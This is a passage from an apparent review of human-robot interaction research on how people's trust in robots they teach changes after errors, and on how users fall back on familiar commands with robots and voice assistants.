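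The ranking of the five failures is uncertain, though, because the differences among them fell just short of the researchers' threshold for strong evidence after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068, against 0.05). The thermos result is also partly an artefact, because 42% of the people who saw that failure thought the robot had succeeded.

When a robot misinterprets a taught phrase, it usually makes a mistake in this sense. A robot that tries to wash a table in the sink, for instance, may move perfectly well. Violette and colleagues' results suggest that such an error would reduce trust less than dropping the spoon would. But someone who taught the robot could easily lose more trust over the wrong plan, because it suggests that their lesson failed, whereas the arm's grip came from the factory. To find out, an experiment would have to show both kinds of error to people who had taught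 a robot.

How far trust falls over a series of errors can also depend on whether the errors are alike. In *Oops, I Did It Again* (2026), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people do a physical task with a robot that made a series of failures. Trust depended on earlier failures as well as the current one, and it fell less when the robot repeated the same type of failure than when the types varied. A repeated failure may look like one fault that the user can work around. If the robot always spills when told to "wash the mug" but does everything else correctly, its owner only needs to avoid that command.

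People may still stop relying on a robot after only a few errors. In the experiment with the glad expressions, participants became less willing to give the robot the task again after as few as two.

### Early mistakes and late ones

Aliasghari and colleagues always put the error at the end of training, immediately before they measured its effect. This could have made the loss of trust look larger than it would have a day later, since Chi and Malle found that the most recent result affects trust. But the robot's good record before the error could also have made the loss smaller than it would have been after an error in the first round.

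Studies of robots that people hadn't taught suggest that early errors damage trust more than later ones. Severe errors had a greater effect on trust when they came at the start, both in a storyboard experiment with 154 participants and in repeated meetings between six people and a physical robot over three weeks. These findings may not carry over to teaching, because people expect a robot that arrives ready to work to be competent on the first day but expect a pupil to get things wrong at first. An early error by a taught robot could therefore reduce trust much less than the same error made after the teacher thinks the lesson is over.

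### Trust can recover while the errors continue

Trust can recover after it falls. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, every participant saw the robot succeed twice after the first video. The robot hadn't apologised or explained anything, but after the second success 95% of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, and every group's average score was higher than at the start.

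People whose first video had shown only a failure still averaged lower than everyone else, at 3.88 against 4.58. Most of the others had also seen a failure, followed by a success in the same video. They had seen three successes in all, against two for the failure group, so the gap may reflect the extra success rather than a lasting penalty for the failure.

Trust can recover even when mistakes interrupt a robot's run of successes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied robots that helped people bathe and eat. One robot wiped shaving cream off the participant's lower leg with a wet cloth. The other, a small arm called Obi, brought a spoonful of food to within a few centimetres of the participant's mouth. Ten younger adults (median age 26) tried both. Nine older adults (median age 83) tried only the feeding robot, because the researchers couldn't move the bathing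 equipment to their residence.

Each task had nine trials in three sets of three, with a seven-item trust questionnaire after each set. The first set went smoothly, and the researchers spread three different errors over the remaining six trials. The bathing robot might stop wiping too early, smear shaving cream on the mattress or press its arm down on the person's leg, in which case the experimenters stopped it. The feeding robot might bring an empty spoon, tilt the spoon out of reach, spill food on the person or catch the bowl and fling food at them.

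The younger adults' ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, technical competence and understandability fell after the second set, then rose almost to their original level after the third, even though the robot was still making errors. The same ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Wald and colleagues don't know why the two tasks differed, but suggest that people may have found the bathing errors less serious. People may also have been startled by the first bathing error and then learned that such errors did them no harm. Chance could have contributed too, because the three errors were split unevenly over two sets, and with only ten people, the set with two errors could have come first for most of them.

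The older adults' ratings of the feeding robot didn't change significantly at any point. The paper describes their trust as more resilient, but it found no significant difference between the two age groups in how much their ratings changed, and nine people are too few to rule out a real fall. Only four of the nine said they had observed an error, compared with eight of the nine younger adults whose answers the researchers could transcribe. Some of the older adults' apparent resilience may therefore come from not noticing the error or not regarding it as one.

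None of these participants had taught the robots they saw fail. A teacher can also regain trust by correcting the robot and watching it improve. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) went on to test whether teaching itself restores trust.

The recoveries also happened in experiments that kept giving the robot chances. Wald and colleagues' participants couldn't influence what the robot did, and Violette and colleagues showed everyone two more successes even if they had bet on the coin. At home, an owner who has lost trust in "wash the mug" can go back to "pick up the mug" and the other primitives. The robot then never runs the learned routine again, so the owner doesn't see the successes that might have restored their trust.

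## Are people more forgiving of a robot they taught themselves?

Teaching a robot can make people more forgiving of its mistakes, but it doesn't always. In one experiment, people who taught a virtual robot kept more of their trust through its early errors than people who only supervised it. But people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. In another experiment, teaching a robot made no difference to trust. Some teachers might be more forgiving because they feel they caused the robot's improvement, but no experiment has isolated the effect of that feeling.

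### Teachers held on to their trust better than supervisors

The clearest evidence of forgiveness comes from Chi and Malle's 2024 experiment. They randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it while it learned to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to teach a robot may already like robots more. The robot made many mistakes early on and almost none by the end of the 15 trials. Participants reported their trust throughout the session, and also how much of the robot's improvement they attributed to their own training.

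Teachers' trust held up better than supervisors' during the early mistakes. Teachers also came to trust the robot with additional tasks more than supervisors did, and they claimed more of the credit for its progress. These differences held even when the robot learned slowly. In Chi and Malle's earlier study, teachers became more willing to depend on the robot for new tasks only if it learned quickly, but that study compared teachers with other teachers. Someone who taught a slow robot may be wary of giving it new tasks but still less wary than someone who only supervised it.

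The teachers probably didn't deserve the credit they claimed, since the experimenters controlled the robot's performance. Their extra trust may not have been calibrated either. If a teacher and a supervisor see equally good robots but expect different things of them, at least one person is wrong. With a robot that really learns, the teacher might be right, because someone who can correct a robot has a reason to expect it to improve. The experiment also provides little evidence about robots that keep performing badly, because this one became nearly flawless.

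### Correcting a system's errors lowered trust in it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, got the opposite result with software for finding faces in photographs. Each of their 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images on which the software had supposedly drawn a box around every face. One group corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed the software would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each image right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

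In fact the software learned nothing, because the researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand. For some participants accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. Each participant saw 18 errors in total.

People who corrected the software trusted it less than people who didn't, however its accuracy changed, and they also gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The effect on trust was fairly small, with making corrections explaining about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers had expected people to trust the software more if their corrections seemed to improve it, and less if they didn't.

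Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Participants could approve a correct image quickly, but had to work on a wrong one. Both groups had to spot the errors, so noticing them can't explain the difference. Being required to make corrections may also have annoyed people. The correcting group also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds for a simulated software update, and the delay alone could have slightly worsened their opinion of the software.

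### Why the two results might differ

Chi and Malle's robot improved a great deal, but that may not be why its teachers were forgiving. Some of Honeycutt and colleagues' participants also saw improvement, with errors falling from nine in the first round to three in the last. They noticed the change, and agreed more strongly that the software was using their input correctly than people whose version stayed at 80%. Even so, the researchers found no sign that improvement cancelled the loss of trust. A larger improvement might have done so, or one that people saw after each correction instead of after every 30 images.

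The effort people put into errors may be a better explanation. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* describes a similar healthcare simulation in which people could either instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both. Teachers who approve good actions may remember the robot's successes as well as its errors. The people correcting face boxes put most of their effort into the software's errors. To test this explanation, researchers could have people do as much work on the images the software got right as on those it got wrong. If trust still fell, memorable errors would not be the main cause.

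People may also have judged the two systems by different standards. A robot that has come to learn how to behave around patients is a beginner, so people may expect it to make mistakes. Software that already draws boxes around faces looks like a finished product, even if someone says it is still learning.

People may also forgive a robot they taught because they feel its behaviour is partly their own work. Someone who deletes a wrong box from a picture may not feel responsible for how the software handles the next one. The teachers in Chi and Malle's study did claim credit for the robot's later behaviour, which fits this explanation. But people who already trusted the robot may have been readier to claim credit for it, so the result doesn't show that this feeling made them forgiving.

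### Does teaching a robot make it feel like one's own?

Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, tested the effect of authorship more directly by varying how much people took part in a robot's learning. NAO, a small humanoid robot, used feedback on whether each choice was right to learn to tell circles, squares and triangles apart, which took about 15 rounds. Some of the 143 adult participants gave this feedback themselves. Others watched an experimenter give it, heard only that the robot had learned about shapes, or heard nothing about its learning.

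Everyone then played a game in which they worked out the shapes and colours of hidden cards from two rules. After a participant answered, the robot gave its own answer, and the participant could then change theirs. The robot secretly followed a different colour rule, so it often got the colours wrong. The table shows the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Taught the robot | Watched the teaching | Heard about the teaching | Heard nothing |
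|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of themselves they had invested in the robot | 3.10 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Sense that the robot was theirs | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Trust in its competence and reliability | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 4.24 |
| Confidence in its colour answers | 3.93 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.42 |

People who taught the robot felt they had put significantly more into it. The groups didn't differ significantly on the other three ratings, which were how much people felt the robot was theirs, how much they trusted it, and their emotional trust, which covers things like warmth and goodwill.

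These results are weaker evidence against forgiveness than they look. Participants rated the robot's competence before the card game, so those ratings can't show how they reacted to its colour errors. Their confidence in its colour answers can show this, and the teachers were no more confident than the other participants. But the teachers had taught the robot shapes, not colours, so they had no particular reason to excuse its colour errors.

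Participants in the experiment also felt almost no sense of ownership, with average scores of about 1.5 out of 7. Tarakli suggests this was because they had no real choice, having been told to teach the robot the correct answers, and because the task had no connection to their own goals. Someone who teaches a robot to wash mugs the way they like has both a choice and a personal stake. A sense of authorship may therefore still matter at home, even though 15 rounds of shape-naming in a laboratory didn't create one.

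There is slight evidence that they are. People who felt more strongly that the robot was theirs also trusted it more, and differences in this feeling accounted for 11% of the variation in trust in its competence. But this is a correlation between two questionnaires, and people who trust a robot may be quicker to think of it as their own.

*Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2023) compared ways for a robot to learn that involved the user to different degrees. The degree of involvement affected how humanlike the robot seemed, but trust depended on how successful people thought the robot was, not on how it had learned. If that holds generally, teaching a robot increases trust mainly when the robot ends up working, and any added forgiveness is a smaller effect.

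### Who gets the blame

The scripted failures in Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay's experiment lowered teachers' trust in the robot as well as in themselves. Teachers who take credit for a robot's progress might also take the blame for its failures, but blaming themselves didn't lead the teachers in this experiment to excuse the robot.

Part of the damage to teachers' self-trust seems to be social. After a failure, teachers also believed that other people would trust them less. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. It indicated that teachers' trust in themselves depended heavily on what they thought others, including the robot, thought of them. Someone whose robot fails in front of guests might therefore lose more confidence in their teaching than someone who is alone when it fails. But the analysis can't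 show whether self-doubt came first, because people who already doubt themselves may assume that others doubt them too.

Owners who take the blame for a mistake can also forgive the robot completely and still distrust the routine. An owner who realises that they forgot to teach the robot to turn off the tap has no reason to think less of the robot. But they are right not to say "wash the mug" until they add the missing step, because they should expect it to cause another flood.

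It makes sense for an owner who can't tell what went wrong to doubt both the lesson and the robot, much as the teachers in the experiment did. Chi and Malle's teachers were in an easier position because their robot kept improving, so they could take credit for many successes and had fewer failures to explain as time went on.

### What teachers do after an error

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) found that people put more effort into teaching a robot after seeing it make a mistake, which suggests that mistakes don't simply put people off teaching. Participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. The robot added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods.

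After each video, participants gave the robot feedback and marked the part of the video it applied to. One group typed whatever they liked. The other had to choose between rating the robot good or bad and giving it an instruction such as "move to left" or "close gripper".

After an error, people spent longer teaching, picked out more specific parts of the video and gave more detailed feedback. Those who had to choose a method mostly gave instructions after errors and ratings after successes. This makes sense, since the robot can't learn from a bad rating what to do instead.

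So people can lose trust in a robot without giving up on it, and they may work harder at teaching it because they expect less of it. But Huang and colleagues' participants had to give at least one piece of feedback on every video. Unlike the owner of a household robot, they couldn't walk away, do the job themselves or use a command they knew would work. The study therefore shows only how people teach after an error when they keep teaching.

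Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, gave people more freedom not to intervene. Each of the 60 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of the 64 trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

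People tended to hold back necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give the better one corrections it didn't need. The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would trust the better robot too much and miss some of its errors, and would correct the worse robot unnecessarily.

This looks much more like withdrawal. The worse robot needed correcting in 48 trials and the better one in only 16, so people may have got tired of pushing the arm. They may also have concluded that pushing it was pointless, since the arm followed a fixed script and never improved. Huang and colleagues' participants saw only four errors and had no chance to find out whether their feedback worked. Teachers may well try harder after the first few mistakes and then stop if nothing changes, but a study would have to follow the same people for longer to show this.

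Holding back corrections could also make a bad robot worse. Wang and colleagues point out that some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. If a robot puts a red square in the blue hole and its discouraged teacher doesn't correct it, such a method would count the mistake as a success.

Stepping in may itself lower a person's trust in the robot. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fitted a mathematical model to the behaviour of people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a separate tracking task. In the model, trust fell after a person interrupted the robot, but could rise after the robot asked for help. The person has to step in either way, but someone who interrupts has decided that the robot is about to fail, and by stopping it can't find out whether it would have. A robot that asks for help shows that it can recognise a task it may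 not manage, which gives its teacher some reason to trust it when it doesn't ask.

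## Why do users go back to wordings they know will work?

Going back to a basic command after a failure is often sensible, because a taught phrase that goes wrong can take more effort than it saves. On a short job, one failure can make the phrase not worth using. Users who can't see what the robot has learned may also give up on phrases that work. When voice assistants fail, people fall back on simple requests, though many later try again. Users of the block-building program Voxelurn, by contrast, came to rely mostly on language they had taught, probably in part because its mistakes had such minor consequences.

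### When a taught phrase is worth the risk

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the length of the job and the cost of a mistake. Suppose a job takes n primitives, the robot's basic commands, and these always work. A taught phrase does the whole job in one command with probability p. If it fails, the user needs r commands to undo the damage and then n primitives to do the job. On average, using the phrase takes

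1 + (1 − p)(n + r)

commands. The phrase saves effort if this is less than n, which means that p has to be greater than (r + 1)/(n + r).

If the robot puts a mug in the wrong place, undoing the mistake might take six commands. If it refuses, there is nothing to undo, so r is zero. The table shows how often the phrase must work to be worth using.

| Length of job | Failure takes six commands to undo | Robot refuses, so nothing to undo |
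|---|---|---|
| 4 commands | More than 70% | More than 25% |
| 12 commands | More than 39% | More than 8% |

This fits the experiment by Karamcheti and colleagues, in which taught phrases saved a lot of work on a 12-action chore but little on most other chores. But the calculation uses invented numbers, so it only shows that users could have behaved this way for good reasons.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of teaching and measures damage in commands. If an owner thinks breaking a mug is as bad as having to give 100 extra commands, a phrase for a 12-command job has to work more than 90% of the time to be worth using.

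### How one failure can end the use of a phrase

Suppose a phrase has worked three times out of four, so its user puts its chance of success at 75%. It then fails again, and the estimate drops to three out of five, or 60%. On a four-command job, the expected number of commands needed when using the phrase rises from 3.5 to 5, so the user should go back to primitives. On a 12-command job it rises from 5.5 to 8.2, which is still well below 12. The phrase would have to fail three more times in a row before primitives became the better choice. The same drop in trust therefore changes reliance only on the short job.

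Users who can't see what a robot has learned may go back to familiar wordings more than they need to. For example, an owner might have taught five phrases, each standing for a job of four commands, and put each phrase's chance of success at 75%. "Wash the mug" then fails because the owner left out a step when teaching it. If they can see the missing step, they can add it and keep using all five phrases. If they can't, they may suspect that the robot is bad at learning in general, lower all five estimates to 60% and stop using every phrase, including the four they taught correctly.

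Owners who trust a phrase too much keep using it and find out when it fails, but those who trust it too little don't use it, so nothing corrects their mistake. Even if owners at first overestimate their phrases as often as they underestimate them, the errors that last will mostly be underestimates.

An owner may still have good reason to try a doubtful phrase if the job comes up often. Suppose they think the phrase is equally likely to work every time or never. Trying it on a four-command job takes six commands on average, two more than using primitives. But if it works, it saves three commands on each later use, so the trial is worthwhile if the owner expects to use the phrase at least twice more. Trying again makes sense for someone who washes mugs every day, but not for a crowdworker on the last of five chores.

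### Knowing which sentences will work

A command language is habitable if people can say what they want in it without using sentences the machine can't handle. The term goes back to work by W. C. Watt in 1968. Habitability depends on how much the language covers and how easily people can tell what it doesn't cover. Users can easily predict what a robot will understand if it accepts only six primitives. If it also accepts wordings similar to its taught phrases, it covers more, but users can find the limits only by trying wordings that fail.

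Those limits can be in odd places. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Interaction* (Wang, 2017) describes an early database program that could answer a question about countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". The user could not tell whether the program lacked the information or could not process the wording.

Wang, one of Voxelurn's creators, also cites a 1995 review that found users confuse these two kinds of failure. A robot's owner who mistakes a wording problem for a lack of ability may never try the wording that works, while one who makes the opposite mistake may keep rewording a request the robot can't carry out.

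Users face a similar difficulty with software that learns from demonstrations on an ordinary computer, because they have to guess which details of their example it picked up. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) draws on the poor record of such software for lessons in making AI usable.

Sticking to familiar wording can also be a skill. Wang describes a game in which 100 people moved blocks by instructing a computer that began with no knowledge of language and learned from their choices. Players who avoided synonyms tended to do better. A robot's owner who always says "wash" and never "clean" may therefore have worked out how the robot learns, and may trust it as much as ever. A change of wording is evidence of lost trust only if it follows a failure and the user gives up a phrase they would otherwise prefer.

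### After a voice assistant fails

Studies of voice assistants can show how habits change over longer periods than a laboratory session, because people have used the assistants at home for years. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of assistants such as Siri in 2014 and 2015. These users typically started with everyday language, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and simplified it until they got the result they wanted. They dropped words, chose more specific terms, spoke more slowly and changed their accents.

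If the assistant failed at an important task more than a few times (between two and six for most people), users made up their minds about it. They often kept using it only for very basic tasks, such as setting reminders. Half of them said they didn't know what it could do.

The seriousness of a possible mistake affected what people let the assistant do, as expected from the calculation. Calling someone by voice saves several taps, but making calls was the task people most often refused to give the assistant, because it might ring the wrong person. One said she "would never risk calling anyone". Even the two most committed users checked messages on the screen for mistakes before sending them.

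Users who knew less about the technology expected more of the assistant at first and forgave fewer failures. After a failure, they were more likely than other users to decide that the assistant couldn't learn, and less willing to try other commands. This supports the idea that people go back to familiar wordings partly because they don't understand the system, but users who know more about technology may also experiment more simply because they enjoy it. Assistants of that period also understood far less than today's language models, so it may now take more failures, or different ones, before people give up.

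After a failure, users sometimes guess instead of going back to a wording they know will work. Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, observed 12 people using a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. When they ran into trouble, they were more likely to guess than to use the on-screen help or recall what they had learned. A calendar user usually loses only a few seconds to a failed guess, but a household robot that guesses wrong might leave a mug in the fridge.

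This guessing doesn't necessarily teach people what a system can do. Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues (2021), in *Try, Try, Try Again*, note that users leave many features of voice interfaces unexplored. They also report that difficulty learning to use these interfaces is the second most common obstacle, after language-processing errors.

### Many people try again

For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users. Many had stopped using the assistant for a task it had failed at but kept using it for simpler things, such as playing music, and later returned to the original task.

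One participant's assistant sometimes confused the names in her contacts. She said that after such a mistake she would place the next couple of calls by hand, then try the assistant again later, when she was walking to her car with her keys in one hand. This makes sense because dialling is harder with one hand full, so a voice command is worth using even if it is less likely to work. Another participant gave up asking the assistant to find a particular sweater online but still used it to shop for groceries.

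These accounts suggest that trust can recover outside the laboratory, but the participants all used a voice assistant at least once a week. Luger and Sellen also recruited regular users, so both studies would have missed anyone who stopped using their assistant after a bad start.

A robot's owner may also have less reason than the phone user to try again. The phone user could expect the assistant to get most names right, and some of Luger and Sellen's participants noticed that speech recognition improved after software updates. An owner whose taught phrase has failed may have no sign that anything has changed since.

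Baughan and colleagues also surveyed 268 people, who read about 12 kinds of failure and rated their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100. Their confidence in its ability averaged 45.3 after it failed to understand a request and 44.0 after it gave wrong information or took the wrong action, a difference that was not significant. But they were significantly more confident that the assistant would do them no harm when it had failed to understand. This roughly matches the calculation's assumption that a refusal, because it is still a failure, can lower the expected chance of success as much as a wrong action does, but leaves the user with less damage to worry about.

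Whether people could see the reason for a failure seemed to matter more. In one example, a user asked how old the fighter Johnny Walker was, and the assistant gave the founding date of the whisky company. That mistake is easier to understand than playing a soundtrack of scary sounds when a user had asked for the theme from the film *Halloween*. Confidence in the assistant's ability averaged 62.6 after ambiguous requests like the first and 42.4 after misunderstandings like the second.

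The 20-point gap fits the idea that unexplained failures do more damage, but it could equally be explained by people's tendency to blame themselves for ambiguous requests. The failures were also hypothetical, and participants didn't rate the assistant before reading about them, so the scores don't show how far confidence fell.

One of the real failures in the survey's collection closely resembles a failed taught phrase. A parent had set up a routine called "wake up the twins", which had worked before, but this time the assistant replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." It might have misheard the name, in which case the parent could repeat the command, or lost the routine, in which case the parent would have to set it up again. The parent can't tell which from the reply.

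### Telling people what a robot can do

People can also word things cautiously before anything has gone wrong, because they don't know what a robot understands. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested whether telling them would help. Participants ordered food from ARI, a humanoid robot waiter that used the language model GPT-4 for its replies. Each of the 113 people in the analysis visited the pretend restaurant three times and met the same version of the robot each time.

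One version said at the start that it would seat the guest and take their order, that it could answer small questions, and that it might not always understand. A second version told the guest what it had heard and what it had expected, but only after it detected a problem. The third just apologised and carried on. The table shows how people spoke to each version.

| When the robot explained itself | Words per utterance, first visit | Second visit | Third visit | One-word utterances |
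|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.63 | 7.72 | 8.15 | 7.7% |
| After a problem | 3.89 | 6.94 | 7.51 | 13.3% |
| Never | 3.92 | 6.04 | 6.92 | 10.6% |

People used significantly more words with the robot that described itself at the start than with the one that never did. They were also less likely to ask for food directly, as in "Pizza", and more likely to give information or ask questions. Reimann and colleagues think people used longer sentences because they were confident the robot could handle them. All three versions of the robot could handle this kind of conversation, so people who kept to single words were limiting themselves unnecessarily.

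People rated their trust in the robot's performance about the same with the opening description (4.83 out of 7) as without any explanation (4.59). The description therefore seems to have changed what people said without significantly increasing their trust in the robot. People who were given the description did enjoy the interaction more. The paper also reports that they were more willing to use the robot again, but the test result (F = 1.48) is too small to be significant with groups of this size. The reported averages and spreads would give an F of about 5, so 1.48 may be a misprint.

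Only 3 of the 37 people who heard the opening description said they were not familiar with social robots at all, compared with 11 of the 40 who got no explanation, so some of the difference in wording could come from experience with robots. It is also hard to tell why sentences got longer from visit to visit, because on the third visit people had to order for a vegan and someone who couldn't eat gluten, which takes more words however much they trust the robot.

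Nobody taught this robot anything, so its designers could write an accurate description in advance. A robot that has just learned "wash the mug" would have to work out what else the lesson applies to. If a language model finds some interpretation for almost any sentence, the robot may refuse less often, but a larger share of its failures may be wrong actions that the user has to undo.

### Why Voxelurn's users kept using what they had taught

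Voxelurn's users mostly gave commands in language they had taught it, rather than keeping to the wordings it understood from the start. They began with a small programming language for placing coloured blocks and could define new commands in terms of old ones. One user defined "add palm tree" as making a brown trunk, going to the top of it and adding leaves, and had to define most of these steps too. Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures. Wang and colleagues report that 72.9% of the commands whose results users accepted were in taught language, rising to 85.9% over the last 10,000.

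When someone typed a command into Voxelurn, the program worked out its possible meanings (almost nine on average) and displayed the results. The user picked the right one, or rejected them all and defined the command. A wrong interpretation therefore took only a moment's attention and left nothing to undo. Under these conditions, people put up with a lot of failure, accepting a result for fewer than 37,000 of the about 64,000 commands they tried, or 57%. By the earlier calculation, a taught phrase that worked 57% of the time would be worth using for a four-command job if failures left nothing to undo, but not if each took six commands to put right.

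The safe wording was also less attractive in Voxelurn than in the household experiment. The robot's users could fall back on plain English such as "pick up the mug", but Voxelurn users had to go back to commands like "select has color orange" or "repeat 3 [add brown top]", so they had more to gain from replacing them.

Voxelurn's users also had much more opportunity to reuse what they taught. They gave an average of about 870 accepted commands each, whereas the household robot's users did five assigned chores. Voxelurn's users also chose what to build, so they could plan structures around commands they already had, such as a row of palm trees. The crowdworkers using the household robot couldn't choose extra chores to reuse a command that worked well, such as one for washing mugs.

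Definitions were shared too, so one person's effort could save everyone time. The researchers encouraged this by paying bonuses to people whose definitions others used most and giving prizes for the best structures. They had admitted only people who could copy a test structure using the original language. Voxelurn's users were therefore skilled and motivated, and less keen users might have taught and reused far fewer commands.

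The 85.9% figure also covers more than routines like "wash the mug". It includes alternative wordings such as "select orange" and abbreviations such as "l" for "select left", which save typing but don't combine several steps. Wang and colleagues argue that people also used complex commands increasingly often, citing the growing length of programs relative to the commands that produced them. But abbreviations would also increase that ratio, because they shorten the commands. The experiment shows that people will abandon the wording they started with, but it doesn't show how much of their work they trusted to long taught routines.

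Voxelurn's users managed this without a clear view of what the program had learned. In his thesis, Wang admits that once the program had thousands of new rules, he couldn't predict what it would do with a particular command. New users had no systematic way to find out what others had taught it. The program also didn't generalise as well as he had hoped. Reordering the words or leaving some out gives about 30 ways to ask for a red cube of size five, and the program treated them all as different.

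This suggests that people can rely on a routine they don't understand if they can check its result before accepting it. Wang recommends this kind of interface for tasks where a result is easier to check than to specify. For example, it is easier to recognise a cat made of blocks than to write the program for it. Household chores don't always meet that condition. A picture of a clean mug on the rack would look right even if the routine had left the tap running.

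## Why is it hard to tell what a robot has learned?

A robot that does a job correctly may have learned any of several rules, and its success doesn't show which one. People often guess by assuming that the robot learns as a person would. New lessons can also change what the robot does without warning, and its polite "ok" can make it seem to understand more than it does. Teachers could find out more by testing the robot on well-chosen cases, but beginners usually choose poor ones.

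### One demonstration, four rules

Suppose an owner shows a robot how to move a red mug from a table to a shelf. The robot might have learned to shelve red mugs, all mugs, all red things, or everything on the table. Each rule fits the demonstration. The accompanying table shows what the robot would do next under each rule.

| Rule learned | Another red mug | A blue mug | A red bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
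| Shelve red mugs | Shelves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Shelve all mugs | Shelves it | Shelves it | Leaves it |
| Shelve all red things | Shelves it | Leaves it | Shelves it |
| Shelve everything | Shelves it | Shelves it | Shelves it |

The owner learns nothing from trying another red mug. Trying both the blue mug and the red bowl lets the owner identify the rule, because each rule gives a different pair of results. An owner who tries only the blue mug and sees the robot shelve it still doesn't know whether the robot would also shelve a wet sponge.

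The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of details. This example has two details, the colour and the kind of object, and the robot may treat each as essential or irrelevant, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. With ten details, such as the size of the mug and the direction of its handle, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. The owner could find the one the robot learned with ten tests, each changing a single detail, but would have to know which ten details the robot takes into account.

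More demonstrations help only if they differ in a way that eliminates possible rules. Ten demonstrations with red mugs leave all four rules possible, but one with a blue mug eliminates two.

Some people vary their examples without being told to. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, asked ten people to teach a simulated robot, played by a researcher, to build walls out of coloured blocks. One teacher showed it several different walls. Another built a blue wall, then scattered the pieces and said, "This is not a blue wall." That second example showed that not every group of blue objects is a blue wall. But the researchers recruited partly from within a research company, so these teachers may have been more methodical than most.

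### Choosing what to show and what to test

Most beginners choose less well. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) asked 30 people with no background in robotics to teach a small robot arm to move through a flat maze. The arm had to reach the goal from anywhere in a 20 by 6 cm starting zone. People taught it by guiding it through the maze by hand as many times as they thought necessary.

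The researchers then calculated whether the robot would succeed from each of 140 starting points. They measured teaching efficiency by dividing the robot's success rate by the number of demonstrations. For example, if a robot succeeded from 126 of the points after six demonstrations, its teacher's efficiency would be 90% / 6 = 15%.

When people couldn't see what the robot had learned, only seven of the 30 people taught it reasonably well, and people tended to give too few demonstrations. They then taught it again with a map that was updated after each demonstration to show which starting points would now work. Everyone got close to full coverage, and median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. The paper reports this as an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, an increase of 76%. Everyone seems to have taught without the map first, so practice may explain some of the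 gain.

Few real jobs are simple enough for such a map. In a second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger arm to pick a chosen plant from a tray of 100 and drop it in a bin. An attempt took about 25 seconds, so testing every position would have taken over 40 minutes. Teaching sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, so the workers had to judge the robot from a few attempts. Sena and Howard divided the workers into four groups, which saw different attempts during teaching.

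| What teachers saw | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Positions left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests they chose themselves | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Tests at the corners and centre of the tray | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

A redundant demonstration adds little or nothing to what the robot can do. Teachers who saw the five fixed tests gave far fewer redundant demonstrations. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration, which it had just been shown, barely helped. Letting teachers choose the tests didn't help much either, which suggests that beginners don't know what to test.

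But those teachers also left the most positions uncovered. If the counts include all 27 sessions in each group, their robots couldn't handle about 31% of the positions, compared with 18% for the robots of teachers who saw no attempts. They got more out of each demonstration but must have given fewer. Sena and Howard suggest that they stopped too soon or ran out of time, since the five tests after each demonstration took about two of their 15 minutes.

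### Expecting it to learn as a person would

Because teachers can't test everything, they rely on a mental model, their picture of what the robot knows, how it learns and what it will do. Much of that picture comes from experience with people. A person who has put away one red mug already knows that mugs usually go together and that the colour doesn't matter. A robot may lack this kind of knowledge. The household robot that had learned to wash a spoon, for example, would have tried to put a table in the sink.

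In *What you need to know about a learning robot* (Beierling, Richter and colleagues, 2023), ten people without a technical background trained a robot arm to hit a ball into a miniature-golf hole. The robot showed them two strokes at a time, and they marked each one good or bad. The researchers then compared how the participants described the robot's learning with explanations from nine specialists.

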